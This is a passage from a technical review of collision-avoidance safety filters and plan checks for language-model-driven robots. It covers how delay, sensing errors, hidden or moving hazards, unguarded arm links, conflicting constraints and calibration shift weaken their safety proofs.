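Adding the route leaves the policy and the barrier unchanged, so this is a fairer test than comparing AEGIS with SafeHarness. Safe success rose only from 47.2% to 49.7%, and avoidance from 64.7% to 69.1%. The difference in safe success is eight episodes out of 320 (80 per suite), which could easily be due to chance. The Object suite improved from 41.3% to 55.0%, but the Goal suite fell from 73.8% to 67.5%. Either the route helps only in some kinds of scene or the test was too small to measure its effect.

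Defenders of filters can also propose that the filter send feedback to the planner. A filter already calculates how far it has changed each command. If it has made large corrections for two seconds and the robot has hardly moved, software could report a probable deadlock and name the obstacle. SafeHarness does something similar by having the agent plan again when the arm stalls, and the Safety Chip does it for plans by explaining each violation to the model. A coding agent can act on such a message, but a vision-language-action model would need either training to do so or a planner above it that can change its instruction. *SafeDojo* (2026) instead retrains the policy on scenes with obstacles so that it causes fewer conflicts.

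### An experiment that would separate the views

None of these studies compares a filter with a plan check using the same planner. Park and colleagues add a route to a filter, but the policy gets no information about the route. Xu and colleagues test their agent with and without its route and contact checks, but never with a barrier filter.

The missing experiment would run one coding agent, with the same skills, cameras, scenes and step limit, in four versions: without protection, with only a barrier filter, with only the route check, and with both. In a fifth version, the filter would also send messages to the agent. The main measure would be safe success, with a separate count of episodes in which the robot stood still until time ran out. Running every version twice, once with camera measurements and once with exact positions from the simulator, would separate perception failures from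 planning failures.

With 320 episodes per version, as in the studies by Xu and Park, such an experiment could reliably detect a difference of about ten percentage points. Detecting a difference of five points would take about 1,200 episodes, and SafeLIBERO's full set has 1,600.

If the filter with feedback did as well as the route check, reporting conflicts to the planner would be enough, and there would be no need to check its routes in advance. If the filter did worse even with feedback, that would support Xu and colleagues' view that safety has to be considered before the robot commits to a motion. The version with both might well do best, because the filter would cover the last 3 cm, where SafeHarness currently hands control to a trained policy without a barrier.

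## Whether the proofs survive real sensing, bodies and delays

A simulator can give a filter the exact position of every object, but a robot in a kitchen has to estimate positions from camera images, and the kitchen may change before it acts on them. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for the proofs. *VLSA* attributes the collisions that occurred despite AEGIS's theorem mainly to perception, which would make them an engineering problem that better sensing and wider margins can solve. Agarwal, who extended the same barrier to more of the arm, claims no guarantee for the working system and treats its lower collision rate as an empirical result. The most sceptical view is that "guarantee" is the wrong word in an open environment, because nobody can list everything that might go wrong.

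Each view holds for some of the assumptions. A margin can cover an error with a known maximum, such as a delay of at most 0.05 seconds, but it can't cover a person the robot never detected.

### Delay

The braking example allowed for the robot's momentum but assumed that braking starts as soon as the person appears. If a safety check runs every T seconds, a person may appear just after one check, and the robot drives on until the next. It then needs a distance of

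d ≥ 0.5 + vT + v²/2a.

At 0.8 m/s with braking of 1 m/s², the forbidden zone and the stopping distance take up 0.82 m. A check every 0.05 seconds adds 0.04 m, so the robot needs 0.86 m. The GPT-4o planner that Hafez and colleagues used answers at most 1.5 times a second, so relying on it instead would add 0.53 m, for a total of 1.35 m. That total is optimistic because a person may appear just after the planner takes an image. If each answer takes the full 0.67 seconds and the planner takes a new image only after finishing the last answer, that person goes unnoticed for almost 1.33 seconds, and the robot needs 1.89 m.

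Many language models are slower still. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) measured the time from an operator's command to the end of the model's response in a task with a humanoid robot. This time included tool calls and rate-limit waits.

| What the robot waits for | Delay | Distance driven at 0.8 m/s | Clearance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter that checks 20 times a second | 0.05 s | 0.04 m | 0.86 m |
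| Planner that answers 1.5 times a second | 0.67 s | 0.53 m | 1.35 m |
| Qwen3 8B on a local graphics card, median | 1.26 s | 1.01 m | 1.83 m |
| GPT-4o-mini, median | 4.4 s | 3.52 m | 4.34 m |
| GPT-4o-mini, slowest 5% of commands | over 13 s | over 10.4 m | over 11.2 m |

A safety margin has to cover the longest delay, which nobody knows for a model in a data centre. In one paper's run with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no caching of earlier text, response times rose from 17.6 to 85 seconds as the conversation grew. The paper concludes that deterministic monitors on the robot must enforce urgent rules, while the language model makes only decisions that can wait for a turn of conversation.

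A person walking towards the robot reduces the clearance both during the delay and while the robot brakes. At a normal walking pace of 1.4 m/s, the required clearance rises from 0.86 to 2.05 m with the fast filter and from 1.35 to 3.4 m with the planner. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) also includes the model's computing time in a safety distance, so designers have to choose the model, brakes, sensors and workspace size together.

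A robot can also keep moving while a slow model runs, if a separate controller decides when to stop. In *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* (2026), a simulated robot drives through a building with pedestrians while a language model interprets a corridor sign or a delivery request. One controller follows the current plan up to the latest safe switching time, after which another brakes the robot to a stop. In the braking example, a robot 3 m from the standing person could keep driving for 2.7 seconds before braking. An answer that took 1.26 seconds would arrive in time, while one that took 4.4 seconds would arrive after the robot had stopped, which would delay the robot without making it less safe. The paper therefore counts late arrivals separately from close calls and wrong decisions.

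A safety check can be slow even when it runs on the robot. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) describes a trained network that serves as a safety filter. Its search for a safe action close to the policy's takes more than four times the 50 milliseconds available. The simulator pauses until the search finishes, so the reported task performance doesn't include the delay. A robot moving at 0.8 m/s would travel at least 16 cm during the search. A faster mode skips the search and executes the network's own safe action.

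Speeding up the policy can also make it perform worse. Agarwal shortened the input to π0.5 and halved its rounds of refinement, which cut each call on a laptop from 343 to 177 milliseconds. In a test with a moving hazard, safe success fell by 3.5 percentage points.

### Errors in measured positions

Suppose the robot's estimate of its state is never wrong by more than ε. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, showed how to keep the invariance proof in this case. The command has to satisfy the barrier condition in every state the robot might be in. Testing them all would take too long, so the filter tests only the estimate x̂, against a stricter condition:

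∇h(x̂)·(f(x̂) + g(x̂)u) − ε(L₁ + L₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

L₁ and L₂ are Lipschitz constants. L₁ limits how much the terms without the command can differ between the estimated and true states, and L₂ does the same for the command's effect on h.

For the robot that approaches a person with a gain of 2, the command always acts directly on the distance, so L₂ is zero and L₁ is 2. The condition becomes

u ≤ 2(d̂ − 0.5 − ε),

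where d̂ is the measured distance. With an error of up to 10 cm, the speed limit at a reading of 0.9 m falls from 0.8 to 0.6 m/s. The robot comes no closer than a reading of 0.6 m, so the true distance is at least 0.5 m. In this simple case the method just widens the forbidden zone by the sensor error.

The term with ‖u‖ matters when the robot can also steer. If the robot misjudges the direction of an obstacle, a command meant to slide past may point partly into it, and the error grows with the commanded speed. This term turns the quadratic program into a second-order cone program, which is slightly harder, but a computer can still solve it while the robot is running.

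Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined it with safe sets built from a fallback manoeuvre and ran it on a real Segway that estimated its state with an onboard stereo camera. Both methods need a bound on the error, which is hard to state for a learned depth network. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, propose a barrier that engineers can design without knowing the size of the error, and demonstrate it in simulation.

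Agarwal tested how much position error a filter can tolerate by shifting the ellipsoid around a stationary hazard away from its fitted position. The filter kept 92% of its reduction in collisions at a shift of 25 mm and 73% at 50 mm. The camera's median error was 21 mm, so ordinary position errors explain only a small part of the failures.

### Objects the robot never detected

The measurement-robust proof assumes that different states always produce different measurements. A person behind a closed door breaks this assumption, because the camera image would be the same if the corridor beyond were empty, and no calculation from that image can distinguish the two cases. A bound on position error doesn't help either, because the filter has no position to add a margin to and no barrier function to tighten.

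Ravichandran and colleagues make this distinction for CORE, whose theorem concerns missed detections instead of position errors. When CORE's contextual reasoning failed in simulation, the vision-language model did identify the hazard in a later image, but too late to prevent the unsafe behaviour. Noise in the depth readings also caused the opposite error by putting false obstacles on the map, which kept the robot from completing a safe task. Reacting to every doubtful reading would reduce missed hazards but cause more unnecessary stops.

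Detecting the wrong object is harder to notice than detecting nothing. In six of 624 episodes in Agarwal's tests, the language model gave the hazard the same plausible but incorrect name, so the filter guarded a different object. The average collision rate was no higher than with the correct name, so the average alone would not have revealed the problem.

The best way to avoid hitting hidden people is to treat unseen space as occupied and drive slowly enough to stop before reaching it. This works for doors and corners because the robot can calculate where its view ends, but the robot has to slow down at every doorway. The rule doesn't help when the software classifies a hazard in plain view as free space, such as a glass door that a depth camera doesn't detect. For these hazards, a designer can measure how often detection fails, as CORE's theorem requires, and add a second type of sensor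 that fails for different reasons.

### Obstacles that move

Several filters call a vision-language model only once, at the start of a task, because the model is too slow for the control loop. If an obstacle moves later, the filter keeps the robot away from the obstacle's old position instead of its new one. The filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (June 2026) updates its estimate of the scene at every step, using a signal that the policy already computes.

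π0.5 contains many attention heads, components that give different weights to different parts of an image. The researchers found one head that gives most weight to the object the policy is about to approach. A separate segmentation network outlines every movable object. Software adds up the head's weights inside each outline over recent images and divides by the area, so a large object doesn't win because of its size. The object with the highest score counts as the target, and everything else counts as an obstacle. If the lead over the second object is too small, the filter treats all objects as obstacles. The attention therefore locates the target, and the hazards are whatever remains.

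The researchers added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO, each of which travels along a line for 1.5 seconds and then stops. They compared their filter, which updates the obstacle's position, with one that received only the exact starting position. Averaged over the four suites, updating the position reduced collisions from 70.8% to 26.9% of episodes and raised safe success from 25.5% to 55.8%. With stationary obstacles, however, the robot collided more often under the updating filter, in 27.4% of episodes against 20.8%.

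The system also barely keeps up with its control rate, since tracking and filtering take 49.3 milliseconds of each 50-millisecond control period on a workstation with two powerful graphics cards. The policy needs another 243 milliseconds for each chunk of eight actions, so the system can hold its rate only if the next chunk is ready before the current one ends.

A more basic objection is that the filter depends on the policy it is supposed to correct. If π0.5 reaches for a wine bottle instead of a juice carton, its attention is probably on the bottle, and the filter then removes the bottle from the list of obstacles. In 80 episodes recorded with a different filter, low attention on the correct object early in the task predicted failure well. Software could treat low attention as a warning to stop, but the researchers haven't tested that.

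Agarwal uses optical flow, which follows small patches of an image from one frame to the next, to move the hazard's ellipsoid. The tracker updates every five control steps, or four times a second. Updating at every step made no measurable difference, and updating once a second left the collision rate about the same. The position error was nearly 5 cm at all these rates, so measuring more often repeated the error instead of reducing it.

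This result depends on the hazard's speed of 5 cm/s. A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves as far in 36 milliseconds as the hazard did in one second. For people, the filter would need fast updates and an allowance for how far a person could move between updates. Agarwal's barrier has no term for the hazard's velocity.

### The rest of the arm

Like AEGIS, the filter in *Your Model Already Knows* guards only the gripper, and the paper reports occasional collisions with the upper arm and elbow.

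Agarwal's multi-link filter, from September 2026, puts one ellipsoid on the gripper, one on the wrist and three along the forearm, leaving the elbow and upper arm unprotected. Each ellipsoid adds a constraint to the quadratic program, which searches for one command that keeps all five away from the hazard. The calculation takes at most 2.2 milliseconds in 99% of steps.

With the same perception and controller, applying the safety constraints to the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced collisions with stationary hazards from 31.3% to 25.2%. Safe success hardly changed, from 51.6% to 52.9%, because in more episodes the arm avoided the hazard but didn't finish the task.

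| Average over six hazard conditions | π0.5 alone | AEGIS | Multi-link filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard disturbed | 65.6% | 35.7% | 27.3% |
| Recorded contact with the robot | 53.9% | 23.6% | 13.2% |
| Task success | 62.9% | 62.6% | 61.4% |
| Safe success | 29.4% | 44.9% | 50.4% |

Five of the six conditions involve a moving hazard. The multi-link filter disturbed the hazard significantly less often than AEGIS. It also had a higher rate of safe success, but that difference could be due to chance. More than half of the remaining disturbances involved no recorded contact with the robot, perhaps because the arm pushed something else into the hazard. On a small physical arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. With so few episodes, the true rate with the filter could be anywhere from 4% to 46%.

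Perception errors account for only a small part of this filter's simulated collisions. In the condition where the hazard moves furthest, the arm disturbed the hazard in 22.4% of episodes when the filter used cameras, and in 18.4% when Agarwal gave the filter the hazard's exact shape and motion.

One possible cause is that the forearm moves in ways Agarwal's filter doesn't predict. The policy commands only the gripper's position and rotation, and a lower-level controller chooses the joint movements. An arm with seven joints can swing its elbow sideways while its gripper stays still. The filter assumes the smallest joint speeds that produce the commanded motion, but the controller may choose others. Filtering joint commands, as Brunke and colleagues do, removes the need for this assumption. An object in the gripper also needs its own ellipsoid, which the whole-arm filter by Wilkinson and colleagues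 provides.

### When no command satisfies every constraint

More ellipsoids and more obstacles mean more constraints, and two constraints that are easy to satisfy separately can be impossible to satisfy together. Suppose a person stands 0.6 m in front of the wheeled robot. With a gain of 2, the robot may drive forward at no more than 0.2 m/s. A second person, 0.6 m behind the robot, walks towards it at 0.5 m/s. To keep that gap from closing too quickly, the robot has to drive forward at 0.3 m/s or more. No speed satisfies both conditions, so the quadratic program has no solution.

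What happens next depends on a choice that the proof doesn't cover:

- Agarwal's software executes the policy's original command. If the policy requests 0.8 m/s, the robot drives at the person in front.
- *Your Model Already Knows* commands an emergency stop. The person behind may then walk into a stationary robot, which *Staleness Deadlines for Motion Plans during Onboard Reasoning* counts separately as a "stopped contact".
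- The barrier formulation in *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) includes a slack variable, which permits a violation but makes it costly. With one slack variable for both constraints, the robot drives at 0.25 m/s and misses each limit by 0.05 m/s.

Dean and colleagues note that engineers often add a slack variable. This ensures that there is always a command, usually a reasonable one, but the safe set is no longer invariant whenever the slack is above zero. Engineers could at least log the slack to measure how often the proof applied.

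Weak actuators cause the same failure with a single constraint, as in the braking example. Large measurement errors can cause it too, because no available command may be enough to offset the penalty for uncertainty. For a stationary scene, the remedy is again to build the safe set from a fallback. With people on both sides, a fallback exists only if the designer also limits how fast those people can approach.

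### Tasks that require contact

A robot cannot wipe a table, open a door or help someone stand up if its filter forbids contact. The filters for vision-language-action models therefore exempt the target, while Agarwal excludes tasks that require contact with the hazard. The exemption removes protection when the robot touches the target, which is when a person holding the other end of the target may need it most.

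The alternative is to limit speed and force, as the slow-contact mode in *Text2Interaction* does, but delay matters here as well. If a gripper moves at 5 cm/s and the filter takes 0.05 seconds to react to contact, the gripper moves another 2.5 mm in that time. Against a padded surface that pushes back with 10 newtons per millimetre, the force rises by 25 newtons, and against one ten times as stiff, it rises by 250 newtons. The safe speed therefore depends on stiffness, which a camera can't measure directly. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* warns that calculating a safety distance doesn't replace contact tests, limits based on the human body, or the risk assessment that robot safety standards require.

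### Many encounters

Small risks add up over repeated encounters, as they do over a single journey. If each of 20 independent encounters is safe with probability 0.99, the chance that all are safe is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. Raising that chance to 0.99 requires each encounter to be safe with probability of about 0.9995.

Encounters in a real building are seldom independent, because a robot that misses a glass door on Monday will probably miss it on Tuesday. If each of the 20 encounters has a 1% risk, the chance that all are safe could therefore be anything from 0.80 to 0.99. The lower limit comes from adding up the 20 risks, which is valid however the failures are related. A designer can therefore divide a whole day's risk limit among the encounters without assuming independence, but the risk allowed for each encounter is then very small and hard to verify. Confirming a failure rate below 0.05%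 with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 trials without a failure.

### Calibration in a changed environment

Conformal prediction, described in the section on risk-aware planners as a way to decide when to ask, can also bound a learned model's errors. *Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) applies it to robots that plan from camera images without a hand-written description of the state. Planning from images is useful for a rope, whose shape is hard to describe with a few measured positions.

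One network compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent state. A second predicts the next latent state from the current one and the command. The researchers compare these predictions with recorded transitions that they kept out of training. For each prediction error e, they calculate a score

r = eᵀΣ⁻¹e,

where Σ is a matrix describing how large the error usually is in each direction. If a plan has T steps and a permitted failure probability of δ, they choose the threshold so that each step exceeds it with probability at most δ/T. The planner allows for every error below the threshold and calculates a tube of latent states around its plan. A third network classifies latent states as safe or unsafe, and the whole tube has to lie in the safe region.

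The theorem guarantees that the latent state stays in the tube for the whole plan with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee depends on exchangeability, the formal name for the earlier condition that new cases are of the same kind as the calibration cases. It covers only the tube, so there is an additional risk that the safety classifier, which the researchers calibrate separately, accepts an unsafe state.

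A change in the environment breaks exchangeability. If errors are normally distributed and a threshold covers 99% of them, a slippery floor that doubles the typical error cuts coverage to 80%. Over 20 independent steps, the chance that every error stays within the threshold falls from 82% to about 1%. Many of these errors would be harmless, but the stated probability would no longer hold.

Nath and colleagues keep the planner within a region of latent states that resemble the calibration data. This can exclude unfamiliar images, but it can't detect a cube that looks the same and weighs twice as much, because only the motion has changed. The robot's own behaviour may also shift the data, since a planner that searches for good plans visits different states from those in the randomised calibration runs. A filter's corrections cause a similar shift, and *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes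 training the policy on more varied demonstrations to address it.

In simulation, under conditions like those of the planner's calibration, the robot obeyed the safety constraint in 100%, 94.3% and 100% of trials on three tasks, with 35 trials per task. With the same planner but no tubes, the robot obeyed it only 30.6% of the time on the second task, which required the gripper to stay below 9 cm, and 69.4% on the third, which involved moving a rope round an obstacle. The tubes clearly help, but these tests don't show what happens when conditions change after calibration. The trials with a real rope used the basic planner without safety constraints, so they didn't test the guarantee.

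The usual remedy is to recalibrate in the new place and keep monitoring the errors. If errors are expected to exceed the threshold in 1% of steps, five such errors in 100 independent steps would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so the robot could slow down or stop when that happens. But this monitoring reacts only after several bad predictions, and the first one may already cause an accident.

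*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* recommends that a design review state which hazards the filter handles, which require a person to step in, and which lie outside the validated envelope. Such a review of the filters and planners above would have to cover the following assumptions.

| Assumption | What breaks it | What the robot then does | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The filter reacts immediately | Computing time and gaps between checks | Drives on before it brakes | Check on the robot; include the longest delay in the clearance |
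| Measured positions are exact | Noise and wrong depth | Enters the forbidden zone while its estimate is still outside | Measurement-robust barrier with a tested error bound |
| The robot has detected every hazard | Hidden people, wrong labels, late recognition | Moves as if the space were free | Slow down near unseen space; measure detection rates; add another type of sensor |
| Hazards stay where the robot last measured them | People and moving objects | Avoids the old position | Track hazards and allow for their speed |
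| The barrier covers the whole robot | An unguarded elbow, upper arm or held object | Hits something while h is positive | Guard every link and load; filter joint commands |
| Some command satisfies every constraint | Conflicting hazards, weak brakes, large sensor errors | Stops, accepts a small violation or follows the unfiltered command, depending on the software | Build the safe set from a fallback the robot can execute |
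| Safety means avoiding contact | Wiping, opening doors, helping people | Can't do the task, or does it without protection | Limit contact speed and force, and test them |
| A small risk per encounter is enough | Repeated use | Accumulates risk | Set a limit for the whole period of use |
| New conditions resemble the calibration data | A new floor, load, room or lighting | Exceeds its error bounds more often than stated | Recalibrate, monitor errors and slow down when they grow |
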